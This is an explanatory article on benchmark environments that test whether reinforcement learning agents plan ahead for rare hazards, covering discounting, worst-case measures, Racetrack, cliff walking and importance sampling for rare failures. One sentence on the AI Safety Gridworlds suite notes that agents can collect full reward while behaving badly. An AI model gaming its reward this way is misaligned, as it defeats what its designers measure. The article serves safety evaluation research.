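# Benchmark environments that test whether reinforcement learning agents plan ahead to avoid rare hazards

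## What does it mean to plan ahead for a rare hazard?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent's actions change its surroundings, and it receives a numerical reward whose total over time it learns to increase. Researchers test agents in artificial worlds called environments, some of which test whether an agent plans ahead to avoid rare hazards. A hazard is anything in the environment that can harm the agent or others, such as a lava pool, a cliff or an obstacle on the road. To stay safe in these environments, the agent must act well before a hazard is close, even though it rarely or never encountered that hazard while learning. Many of these environments are grid worlds, in which the agent moves between cells on a flat board, while others simulate robots or traffic.

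People face the same problem when they drive at night. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's undated safety flyer *Driving at night can be deadly*, low-beam headlights let a driver spot an object about 160 feet ahead, but a car at 60 mph needs 359 feet to stop, including the 132 feet it travels before the driver touches the brake. A driver who stays at 60 mph on an unlit road is therefore safe on every trip until there is an object in the lane. By the flyer's formulas, the car would then hit the object at about 56 mph. To stop in time, it would have to be traveling at about 36 mph or less.

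The exact figures depend on the lamps and on assumptions about drivers. In *Test Results* (2015), the American motoring association AAA found that low beams reached 300 to 450 feet. It also used road designers' more conservative stopping distances, which gave top speeds of 39 to 52 mph for stopping within that range. By either estimate, a car at 60 mph cannot stop within the distance its low beams light. Rule 126 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* tells human drivers to choose a speed at which they can stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. Georgia Department of Driver Services' *Driving at Night* explains that a driver going faster will not have time to stop after seeing a hazard. A learning agent usually gets no such rule and has only its rewards and experience, which favour speed on nearly every trip.

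The case combines three demands. One is to act early. Unless the driver can swerve, the car at 60 mph passes its point of no return, a state from which no sequence of actions avoids the catastrophe, 359 feet before the object. The object becomes visible some 200 feet later. For a little over two seconds the crash is already settled and nothing in view gives it away. (A catastrophe is an outcome that the designer of a test counts as unacceptable, such as a crash, as opposed to merely arriving late.)

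Rarity is a separate difficulty. Suppose something lies in the road on one trip in a thousand. A driver who speeds every night has about a nine in ten chance of getting through a hundred trips unharmed, and each safe trip gives the driver more evidence that speeding is worthwhile.

A hazard can also be unfamiliar. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, give the example of a self-driving car that meets a snow-covered road for the first time. Snow makes the road more dangerous and also makes the car's experience less reliable, because the road looks unlike anything the car has learned from.

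A hazard can make one of these demands without making the others. A sharp bend on a daily commute calls for early braking, but it is neither rare nor strange. A deer that wanders up to a car in a traffic jam is rare, but the driver does not need to have done anything in advance. When a benchmark combines all three demands, an agent may crash because it looked too few steps ahead, had too few examples to learn from, or drew the wrong conclusion from a strange scene, and researchers cannot tell which from the crash count alone.

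### States, policies and returns

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For the night drive, the state would have to include the car's speed, its lane and whatever the headlights show. The model can treat the dark road beyond as random, with some small probability that an obstacle appears when the headlights reach a new stretch.

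A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. "Brake whenever the speed exceeds 36 mph on low beams" is part of one. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, and researchers usually shrink the later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number below one that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each further step into the future:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Suppose that speeding earns one point more per step than driving slowly, for ten steps, and that a crash costing 50 points follows on the eleventh. Measured against the slow drive, the return of speeding is

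- 9.56 − 45.22 = −35.66 with γ = 0.99, so the best policy is to slow down;
- 2.00 − 0.05 = +1.95 with γ = 0.5, so the best policy is to speed and crash.

The break-even point lies near γ = 0.78. Below it, an agent that predicts the crash perfectly may still maximise its return by crashing. The discount factor therefore has to suit the planning horizon, the number of steps an agent must look ahead to choose the right action now. A rough guide to how far ahead an agent looks for a given γ is 1/(1 − γ), the total weight of all the steps in an endless run, which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 2 for γ = 0.5.

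An agent can learn with a different discount factor from the one used to score it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of small test worlds from the AI company DeepMind, used no discounting in its environments but trained its agents with a factor of 0.99 to keep the learned values from diverging. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, so a reward on the 100th step counted for about 37% of its full value in learning and all of it in the score. This mild distortion gives late rewards and penalties less weight in learning.

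### Two kinds of uncertainty, and the worst cases

When outcomes depend on chance, the usual goal is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all the ways a run could go. Whether that average is a sensible guide depends partly on the source of the uncertainty. Mohammedalamen and colleagues use a die to illustrate two sources. Someone who knows that a die is fair still does not know which number will come up. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment and cannot be removed with more data. Someone who does not know whether the die is loaded has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and would be removed by enough rolls. A driving agent may have an excellent estimate of how often debris falls off lorries but no information about how snow affects its brakes. If its single best estimate is that snow is harmless, a method that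 guards only against chance events will not make it slow down for snow.

An average return can also hide rare disasters. If a fast driver gets a return of 10 on 95 of 100 drives and crashes on the other five, with a return of −50 each time, its mean return is 7. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases. The fast driver's CVaR is −50 at 5%, which covers only the crashes, and −20 at 10%, which also includes five good drives. A slow driver that gets 6 on every drive has a lower mean but a higher CVaR, at 6 for both levels. An agent that prefers the slow policy is cautious, meaning that it gives up some expected reward to avoid bad outcomes. The benchmarks mainly concern caution about outcomes the agent is unsure of because the situation is new.

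CVaR can still understate rare hazards. If crashes happen once in a thousand drives, CVaR at 5% is 8.8, because crashes make up only a fiftieth of the worst 5% of drives. A sample of 100 drives would most likely contain no crash, and its CVaR would then be 10. An evaluator has to choose a fraction small enough to isolate the crashes and then find enough crashes to average.

CVaR guards against bad luck if the hundred cases are runs on the same road, and against the agent's own ignorance if they are hypotheses about what the road is like. Mohammedalamen and colleagues use hypotheses. Their method draws N candidate reward functions from the agent's beliefs and improves the policy against the k candidates under which it does worst. As N grows, this approximates CVaR at the fraction k/N.

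### Rare, absent or moved

An agent's familiar environment is the one it trained in. A novel environment is a changed one in which researchers test the agent without further learning. A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training and those of testing or use. These terms help distinguish the quite different situations that "a hazard the agent hardly knows" can describe.

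A hazard may simply be rare in training. For example, a fallen branch might block the road on one night in a thousand, equally often in training and in the test. With more training, the agent would eventually experience the crashes it hasn't yet seen, along with whatever harm they cause.

If a hazard is absent from training, more of the same training will not teach an agent to avoid it. A driver who learned in a hot country has no experience of black ice, and another ten years of practice there would not help. The driver can only reason from something similar, slow down because the road looks odd, or follow a rule someone else supplied.

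The agent may also know the hazard well but encounter it in a new place, as when roadworks move the lane to where the ditch used to be. In the lava test in AI Safety Gridworlds, the edge of a lava lake moves by one cell between training and test. Until the lava moves, it is impossible to tell whether the agent has learned that lava is bad or only learned a route that happened to miss it.

Not every benchmark fits this distinction neatly. In the driving grid of Mohammedalamen and colleagues, obstacles lie only in the ditches during training but appear on the road in the test, so the agent has seen obstacles before but has never been penalised for hitting one on the road. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Longer training in the familiar environment helps with the branch but not with the ice, and coping with moved lava doesn't show that an agent is cautious towards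 something it has never met.

### Why researchers use grids

The grids in AI Safety Gridworlds are at most ten cells by ten, which makes them much simpler than a real road, but a researcher can list every state. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) includes a four-by-four grid with fire as the catastrophe, which has sixteen states, one for each cell. Adding a single movable box would raise the number to as many as 240, since the agent has sixteen possible positions and the box has fifteen for each of them. Designers therefore use few objects to keep the number of states small.

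With a full list, researchers can compute the best policy, usually by value iteration. This method starts by giving each state a value of zero. For every action available in a state, it adds the immediate reward to γ times the average value of the states that may follow, then keeps the largest result as the state's new value. After enough repetitions the values settle, and the best action in each state is the one that yields the largest result. Researchers can then compare an agent's return with the best possible return, so they know whether the task was possible. They can also work backwards from the catastrophes to mark every point of no return.

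Grids also let a designer isolate one safety problem. In a realistic simulator, a crash may come from poor vision, clumsy steering or a lack of foresight, and it can take a lot of work to tell which. In AI Safety Gridworlds, the agent receives a numerical code for each cell and moves one cell in the direction it chooses unless something blocks the way, so a failure is unlikely to come from poor vision or clumsy steering.

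Leike and colleagues also argue that grids are useful as a minimal check, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a toy board is unlikely to behave safely where the stakes are real and testing is much harder. This is plausible, but a bad result can come from poor exploration as well as poor foresight. They report that random moves are an inefficient way to explore a grid, and that their agents needed quite a lot of tuning to earn good rewards at all. A good result supports even less, since, as they point out, a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

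Grid worlds were used to teach reinforcement learning before they were used to test safety. *Gridworld*, an online demonstration, reproduces an example from the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning*. The grid has five rows and five columns, a penalty of 1 for walking off the edge, and two special cells that give rewards of 10 and 5 and then move the agent elsewhere. None of the outcomes is catastrophic. OpenAI Gym, a general collection of environments from 2016, had a few safety tasks, all about balancing a pole on a cart. In November 2017, *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) announced DeepMind's suite of nine grids covering eight safety problems. Each grid has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. In four of the problems the two differ,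 so an agent can collect full reward while behaving badly. In the other four, including the lava test, they are identical, so the reward favors safe behavior, but the agent has to work out how to achieve it. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the suite alongside Safety Gym, in which simulated robots move about a plane and a cost signal, separate from reward, counts safety violations. The grids are still in use. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) evaluates agents on five of them, giving the agents a written description of the layout and the available moves but no hint of what makes a move dangerous.

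## How does a grid world force an agent to act before the danger arrives?

In the simplest grid worlds, an agent can wait until it is right next to a hazard and still avoid it. To force an earlier decision, a designer has to put time between the last action that can prevent the harm and the harm itself. Momentum, limited sight, delayed effects, irreversible moves and other moving agents all do this.

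### Cliff walking, where the hazard is one step away

Cliff walking, an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, has none of these features. In Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, the board has four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal is in the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are the cliff. EnvPool's *toy text* lists a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for stepping into the cliff, which also sends the agent back to the start. The run ends only when the agent reaches the goal. The shortest route follows the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17.

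The textbook uses the cliff to compare two learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. Both usually take the action with the highest estimate but pick a random one 10% of the time, so that they keep exploring. After each step they move the estimate for the action just taken towards a target, which they calculate differently:

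- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state s′.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is a random one.

Q-learning therefore learns the value of the edge route for an agent that never makes a random move, and it walks along the edge. Sarsa's estimates include the random moves. A quarter of those go down, so an agent on the edge has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each of the ten cells, or about 22% over the whole crossing. The agent loses about 2.5 points per cell on average this way, whereas walking one row higher adds only two steps in total. In the textbook's experiment, Sarsa learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid and earned more reward during training than Q-learning, which kept falling off.

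Sarsa's detour only compensates for the agent's own random moves, so it isn't evidence of foresight. If the agent gradually stops exploring, both Sarsa and Q-learning end up on the shortest route, along the cliff edge.

The task tests little foresight because the agent never has to act before the last moment. From any cell above the cliff, only the move down is harmful, so an agent that looked one step ahead would never fall. The cliff isn't a rare hazard either, since an agent can fall off it many times in training and learn from each fall. EnvPool also has a slippery version, in which each move is equally likely to go in the intended direction or to either side. An agent moving right along the edge then has a one-in-three chance of falling at each step. It can still wait until it reaches the edge before avoiding the danger, because a move up can only slip left or right.

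### Finding the point of no return

On a small grid, a researcher can find every point of no return, where the agent is doomed whatever it does, by working backwards:

1. Mark every catastrophic state.
2. Mark every other state in which all available actions lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

On the ordinary cliff board, step 2 adds no cells to the marked region, because every cell outside the cliff has at least one safe move. In an environment that tests foresight, the marked region extends well beyond the hazard.

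When an action can have several outcomes, a researcher can use one of two rules to mark states. The stricter rule marks a state only if every outcome of every action is a marked state, so a crash is certain. The looser rule marks a state if every action has some chance of leading to a marked state, so the agent can no longer guarantee its safety. The looser rule marks more states, and in a very noisy environment it may mark nearly all of them.

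### Racetrack and the cost of momentum

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game, and researchers later adopted it to test planning and learning algorithms. A car has to get from a start line to a goal line on a map with walls. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller et al., 2020) describes it as a simplified model of autonomous driving that leaves out traffic, changing weather and fuel.

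The state consists of the car's position (x, y) and its velocity (vx, vy), measured in cells per step. On each step the agent changes vx and vy each by −1, 0 or +1, which gives nine possible actions. The road is wet, so with probability 0.1 the chosen change has no effect. The car then moves in a straight line at the resulting velocity. It crashes if it lands on a wall or outside the map, or if its path crosses a wall. Without that last condition, a fast car could jump over walls. The game ends when the car crashes or reaches the goal line.

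Suppose the car is heading straight for a wall at speed v and has no room to turn. If it brakes on every step and the brakes always work, its speed falls to v − 1 before it moves, then to v − 2, and so on. The distance it covers before it stops is

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = v(v − 1)/2.

A car braking from speed 5 covers 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells before it stops, because it slows down before it moves in each step. If it moved first and then slowed down, it would cover 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 cells.

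A car at speed 5 with ten free cells ahead must therefore brake now. If it keeps its speed for one step, it has five free cells left but still needs ten to stop. It can no longer avoid the wall, though it won't hit it until two steps later. The table shows how this delay grows with speed. Its last column counts the steps from the last useful chance to brake until the crash, for a car that keeps its speed.

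| Speed (cells per step) | Cells needed to stop | Steps from last chance to crash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 5 |
| 20 | 190 | 10 |

The stopping distance grows roughly with the square of the speed, but the number of steps grows only in proportion to the speed. Using momentum to test long foresight therefore requires a very large grid. To make an agent look 30 steps ahead, a designer would need a car at speed 59 and a straight of 1,711 cells.

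The wet road makes it dangerous to brake at the last possible moment. With exactly ten free cells, all five braking actions have to work, so the car stops in time with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and crashes the other 41% of the time. If it starts to brake one step earlier, it has five more cells to spare, and the chance of a crash falls to about 8%. Once no sequence of actions can prevent a crash, a failed action can't prevent it either, because it only leaves the velocity unchanged, which the agent could also have chosen.

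### Drivers that stay away from the edge

Gros and colleagues compared drivers that learned by imitation with a driver that learned from rewards. The imitators copied a planner that finds the route with the fewest steps. Some learned only from a fixed set of about 100,000 examples. Others also drove on their own while the planner supplied the best action for each state they reached. The reinforcement learner had no examples and received 100 points for reaching the goal, −50 for a crash and nothing otherwise. A discount factor of 0.99 made earlier finishes worth more.

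On a dry road, every driver that began at the start line finished every run. On the wet road, the reinforcement learner reached the goal more than 1.5 times as often as the best imitator, but it took more steps on its successful runs than any other driver.

The researchers then looked at single decisions, calling an action fatal if it made a crash unavoidable. Starting from random positions, the neural networks trained on fixed examples chose the optimal action most often but did poorly over whole runs. The reinforcement learner chose fatal actions more often than these networks did but crashed less. Gros and colleagues infer that it avoids states where a fatal mistake is easy to make.

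That explanation fits the braking arithmetic. The quickest route leaves no spare cells, so it is safe only if the driver makes every later decision correctly. A network that copies the route almost perfectly will eventually brake one step late. The comparison is not entirely even, because the planner's examples minimized the number of steps, while the reinforcement learner was penalized for crashing and could also practise on the wet road. The result shows that an agent can learn to leave a margin after crashing often enough in training, but not that it would leave one for a hazard it has never encountered.

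### When the agent cannot see far enough

The drivers in that experiment received their distance to the nearest wall in eight directions. But an agent that can see only a few cells ahead may have to slow down before it sees a hazard.

Suppose the Racetrack car can see ten cells ahead on a dry road. Its highest safe speed is 4, even though it can stop from speed 5 within ten cells. If a wall stands in the eleventh cell, just out of sight, a car at speed 5 covers five cells before the wall comes into view, which leaves too few cells to stop in. At speed 4, it would have six cells left and need exactly six. To travel steadily at speed v, the car must see at least v + v(v − 1)/2 cells ahead. The second term is the stopping distance, and the first v corresponds to the distance a human driver covers before touching the brake.

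In POSGGym's *Driving*, two or more cars share a grid world, each with its own destination and a limited view. By default, an agent sees three cells ahead, one behind and one to each side. It can reverse, stand still, or drive forward at one or two cells per step, and each action changes its speed by at most one level. It gets up to 0.5 points for progress and another 0.5 for arriving, and it loses 1 point if it collides with another car. Hitting a wall only stops the car. According to the documentation, an agent has to plan to brake in time.

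If a change of speed takes effect before the car moves, as in Racetrack, a view of three cells is just enough for a car at top speed to avoid a stationary obstacle, but not an oncoming car. Two cars approaching each other at top speed close the gap by four cells per step. With three empty cells between them, neither can see the other, and they collide on the next step. To prevent this, one of them would have had to slow down or turn earlier, in case another car was coming.

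How early an agent must act therefore depends on how the other cars behave. POSGGym's *Driving* policies include five hand-written drivers that can share the road with the agent. The most timid never drives at full speed and stops whenever it sees another car. The most aggressive drives at up to full speed and ignores other cars, and the other three fall in between. An agent trained only with timid drivers could learn to enter junctions fast, because the other cars always stopped for it.

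A planning agent can try to work out what kind of driver it is facing. *POSGGym* (Schwartz, Newbury et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that barely slows down as it enters an intersection. An agent that thinks the driver could be either cautious or aggressive should now consider aggressive more likely and keep a larger distance. In the experiments, combining planning with reinforcement learning could do better than either alone when the agent's model of the environment and the other agents was correct. The combination could do worse when the model of the other agents was wrong. Looking further ahead helps only if the agent predicts the others reasonably well, and a rare kind of driver is the hardest to predict.

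### Traffic and lasting damage on the racetrack

*Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*, by Gros, Groß and colleagues, presented a version of Racetrack with traffic in July 2025. Other cars enter at the open ends of the streets, keep to the right-hand lane, turn at random at junctions and always move one cell per step. The agent has to follow a route from a navigation system without an accident. A generator assembles a new map from tiles of nine by nine cells for every training run, so the agent cannot just memorize one track.

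Some cells also affect how the car moves. Ice may push it in a random direction, and sand may stop it. Broken road may damage the tyres, which limits the car to one cell per step for the rest of the run. A car can trigger these effects in any cell it passes through, including those between its old and new positions.

An irreversible move creates a point of no return only if it removes every way of avoiding a catastrophe. The tyre damage is irreversible but doesn't do this. A damaged car can still reach the goal, and it is even less likely to hit a wall because it can stop at once from speed 1. However, it takes longer and can't accelerate out of another car's way. By contrast, an agent that can push boxes but not pull them might block the only exit from a room that will later flood. It could then walk around unharmed for fifty steps, even though it could no longer escape the flood.

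To find dangerous moments in the traffic, Gros and colleagues count the steps D until the agent would hit another car if both kept their current velocity. A crash has D = 0, and their display highlights states with D up to 3. D is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure how close the agent is to the point where a crash becomes unavoidable. If a stationary car blocks a narrow street, an agent with D = 2 can still stop in time at speed 2, but not at speed 5, where it has at most nine free cells and needs ten to stop. A low D therefore means that the agent must act, but not that it can still avoid the crash.

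The researchers had 68 students judge such situations from recordings of a trained driver, deciding, for example, whether an accident was avoidable, whether random effects had caused it, or whether the driver had escaped by luck. Half of the students used the full display, and the other half saw only the paths and the moments when random effects occurred. When the students classified seven given situations, the two groups did not differ significantly. When they had to find examples themselves, those with the full display gave about 15% more correct answers, a statistically significant difference. The study measured how well people understood the driver, not how safely it drove.

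### How discounting limits foresight

A designer can also delay the harm without any momentum. Suppose a car passes the last petrol station before a desert. Stopping there costs 5 points, while driving past leads to an empty tank 30 steps later, which costs 50. Each step multiplies the weight of the penalty by the discount factor γ:

- With γ = 0.9, the penalty keeps 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of its weight. It counts for about 2 points, so the best policy is to drive past.
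- With γ = 0.99, it keeps about 74% and counts for 37 points, so the best policy is to stop.

At γ = 0.9, more training or a better model of the car would not change the agent's choice. The agent would fail the test because of the discount factor, so the failure tells the researcher nothing about its ability to predict. The discount factor matters much less over short distances. A penalty three steps away, as in the Racetrack example at speed 5, keeps 73% of its weight at γ = 0.9.

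A lower discount factor also gives the agent more incentive to finish quickly in Racetrack, where its only positive reward comes at the finish. With a factor of 0.99, finishing one step later reduces the value of that reward by 1%. If a crash would happen at about the same time as the finish, an extra step is worth taking whenever it lowers the chance of crashing by more than about 0.7 percentage points. With a factor of 0.9, it would have to lower the chance by nearly 7 points, so the agent will accept risks that it would avoid with the higher factor, even when the danger is only a few steps away.

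Even with a high discount factor, an agent does not easily learn about a distant hazard. Q-learning updates each state from the one that follows it, so information about a crash spreads backwards one step at a time. Since each update uses the value of the best action in the next state, the estimate for a doomed state stays too high until the agent has learned that every action there ends badly. At speed 5 with nine free cells ahead, the agent has to learn that braking and keeping its speed both fail. This usually takes more experience when there are more steps between the mistake and the crash.

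### A short test for any environment

In a run that ends in catastrophe, the number of steps between the agent's last chance to avoid the harm and the harm itself measures how much foresight the environment demands. This number is one for the cliff, three for the Racetrack car at speed 5 and 30 for the car that passes the petrol station. If it is one, a good score shows that the agent reacts correctly to what is next to it, and a planner would have no advantage.

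It also matters whether the agent could see the hazard when it had to make that choice. A driver going 60 mph on low beams can't see an obstacle in time to stop, so the driver has to slow down while the road still looks empty.

How many steps ahead an agent must look depends on its behavior as well as the environment. A Racetrack car that never exceeds one cell per step can always stop at once, so it never has to look more than one step ahead, but it takes a long time to finish.

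## How does rarity distort training and testing?

The reinforcement learner on Racetrack learned to leave a safety margin after crashing many times during training. But if a hazard appears in only one episode in 10,000, an agent may encounter it too rarely to learn from it, and a researcher may test the agent for a long time without seeing it fail. Even an agent that knows the exact odds may accept the risk, because avoiding the hazard reduces its total reward more than the occasional crash does.

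### Too few crashes to learn from

Suppose an agent makes the same trip repeatedly and can choose between two routes. The slow route always earns 8 points. The fast route earns 10, but on one trip in 10,000 the agent crashes into an obstacle and loses 100,000 points. Crashes lower the fast route's average by 10 points per trip, to 0, so the slow route is much better.

An agent that judges each route by its average result so far can't discover this until it crashes. Until then, it values the fast route at 10 and prefers it. The chance that it hasn't crashed is about 90% after 1,000 fast trips and still about 37% (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) after 10,000.

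One crash may not be enough either. Many learning methods move an estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result, so older results count for less over time. With a fraction of 10%, a crash lowers the estimate for the fast route from 10 to −9,990. If the agent still takes that route occasionally, 81 trips without a crash raise the estimate above 8 again, and the next crash is on average 10,000 trips away.

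Neural networks have a related problem, which *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) calls the curse of rarity. A network learns from the average of many small corrections, nearly all from moments unrelated to crashes. Random variation in those corrections can obscure the few that relate to crashes.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) saw signs of this in a simulated humanoid that learned to stand without falling. They tested 50 versions of the agent saved at regular intervals during training and measured how often each fell. Later versions were not reliably safer than earlier ones, even though average return usually rises fairly steadily in training. The researchers' explanation is that the agent fell too rarely for training to bring the failure rate down.

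### When accepting the risk is correct

If a crash subtracted 10,000 points instead of 100,000, crashes would lower the fast route's average return by 1 point, to 9, compared with 8 for the slow route. An agent that maximizes its average return should then take the fast route and crash once in 10,000 trips, and more training would only reinforce that choice.

Such an agent should take the risky route whenever the probability of a crash times its cost is less than what the route gains. Here the gain is 2 points, so the break-even cost is 20,000 points. If the designer sets the penalty below that, crashes aren't evidence of a failure of foresight, because the risky route has the higher expected reward.

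Uesato and colleagues run the same calculation for a company that considers one crash worse than the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. For that company, a car that crashes more than once in 100 million miles isn't worth deploying. Choosing a penalty therefore means choosing an acceptable crash rate, so the size of the penalty is an important part of how a benchmark scores caution.

### What a clean test record proves

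Suppose that an agent fails with probability p in each test episode, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A researcher can reject a given failure rate with 95% confidence if a clean record would have had a chance of 5% or less at that rate. The borderline rate is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If an agent has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound p on its failure rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three.

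A thousand episodes without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above 0.3%, which is 30 times the rate in the two-route example. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 episodes, a researcher needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure, or about 47,000 if the test allows one failure.

The rule applies only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the agent will be used. If neither the grid nor the agent involves any chance, 30,000 runs from the same starting cell are identical and count as one trial.

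In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, a typical trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. Training took just under 300,000 episodes, and a random test of 300,000 would still have had a 6.5% chance of finding no falls. When the researchers used random testing to pick the most reliable of their 50 saved versions, 36 had not failed by the end, so the test could not rank those 36.

Estimating a failure rate takes even more episodes than setting an upper bound on it. To get within 30% of the true rate at 90% confidence, a researcher needs (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30 failures. At one failure in 10,000 episodes, that means 300,000 episodes. A simulator can run that many, but human drivers crash so rarely that it would take hundreds of millions of miles on real roads to show that an autonomous vehicle matches their record.

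### Making the hazard frequent and correcting for it

With importance sampling, a researcher can make a hazard appear much more often in a simulator than it would under the true conditions, then correct the result by weighting each episode. The weight is the episode's probability under the true conditions divided by its probability in the altered simulator.

Suppose an obstacle appears in one episode in 10,000, and a researcher raises this to one in ten. An episode with an obstacle gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, and an episode without one gets 0.9999/0.9 ≈ 1.11. In 1,000 episodes, the agent meets about 100 obstacles. If it hits 40 of them, the raw crash rate is 4%, but the weighted rate is 40 × 0.001/1,000, or 4 in 100,000. At the true obstacle rate, the researcher would need about a million episodes to see 40 crashes.

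*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) brought this into reinforcement learning. Its simulator has ordinary transitions, which depend on the agent's actions, and rare events, which occur with a small known probability regardless of what the agent does. The researcher can change only that probability. The algorithm estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy and multiplies each transition's update by that transition's weight.

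It also adjusts how often rare events occur in simulation. At first they occur half the time in every state. The algorithm then estimates what share of a state's value comes from rare events rather than ordinary transitions, and moves the simulated rate towards that share. Rare events therefore become more frequent in states whose value depends more on them.

Frank and colleagues first tried this method on random environments with ten ordinary states and one rare state, which the agent entered with a probability of one in 1,000. They compared it with ordinary temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning and Sarsa. The ordinary method did worse even with 2,300 times as many steps of experience.

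Their larger test was a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed about once every 1,460 days, and the algorithm raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days. Its estimates settled quickly, while the ordinary estimates varied widely and needed longer runs to reach the same value.

The method evaluates a policy without improving it. It also applies only to hazards that arise independently of the agent's actions, such as a branch falling on the road, and so excludes skids caused by speeding. More than a decade later, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Accelerated Policy Evaluation with Adaptive Importance Sampling* that most methods that adapted the sampling in this way were still limited to small finite sets of states.

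The weighting also depends on the true rate, which can be hard to know. If obstacles appear once in 2,000 episodes instead of once in 10,000, the weighted crash rate in the example is too low by a factor of five, however many episodes the researcher runs. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) notes that when a policy moves from a simulator to the real world, nobody knows the real distribution explicitly, and even the simulator's can only be approximated.

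The weights can also become unstable. When an alteration affects every step, an episode's weight is the product of the ratios for all its steps, so a ratio of 1.1 at each step produces a weight of nearly 14,000 after 100 steps. If the altered simulator makes one kind of crash rarer than it really is, the few crashes of that kind carry very large weights. Until one occurs, the estimate will usually be too low.

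### Searching for failures with a learned predictor

A researcher can also focus on situations where a particular agent is likely to fail. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how likely the agent was to fail, given an episode's starting conditions. In their driving task, in the racing simulator TORCS, the starting condition was the shape of a randomly generated track, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. For the humanoid, the starting condition was a standing pose, and falling counted as a failure.

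The predictor needs examples of failure, but the finished humanoid would have failed only about three times in 300,000 episodes. The researchers therefore trained the predictor on records of earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. They could collect these records while training the agent, so the predictor required no extra episodes.

To find a failure, they then repeated three steps:

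1. Draw 1,000 tracks, or 10,000 standing poses, at random.
2. Pick the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
3. Run the agent on it, and stop if it fails.

They also used the predictor to estimate failure rates by importance sampling. They chose starts in proportion to the square root of the predicted probability of failure, then weighted the results to correct for choosing risky starts more often. If the predicted probability was 100 times as high on one track as on another, they chose that track ten times as often. The square root gives the most precise estimate because the same start can end well or badly by chance.

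The table shows how many episodes each approach needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents, and estimates had to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a driving failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find a humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
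| Estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The predictor helps less with estimating a failure rate than with finding a failure, because an estimate needs samples of every important kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one. The search also reduces testing time by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of episodes. Counting the time to train the predictor, it found driving failures 27 times faster than random testing and humanoid failures 61 times faster.

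This depends on the earlier agents failing in similar ways to the final one, which might not hold in a test of foresight. A weak Racetrack driver that always crashes in the first bend never reaches the long straight where a better driver builds up too much speed, so the predictor would learn nothing about the straight from the weak driver's crashes.

Researchers have since applied importance sampling to language models, whose outputs vary by chance even for the same input. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) argue that learning to score how close an output is to failure is itself a rare-event problem, because ordinary runs contain so few failures. Instead, they use a smoother substitute for the yes-or-no failure signal to adjust the model's parameters until failures become common, then weight each output by how likely the original model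 was to produce it.

For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small language model, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16 for events rarer than one in ten million. The larger of the two models tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters.

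### Training on the critical moments only

Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the traffic around a self-driving car, while the car itself stayed fixed. The surrounding vehicles learned when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Even for them, crashes were too rare to learn from in the usual way, so the researchers edited the training data:

1. For each moment, they computed an approximate upper limit on the chance of a crash within a short window, such as the next second.
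2. They discarded the moments with no appreciable risk.
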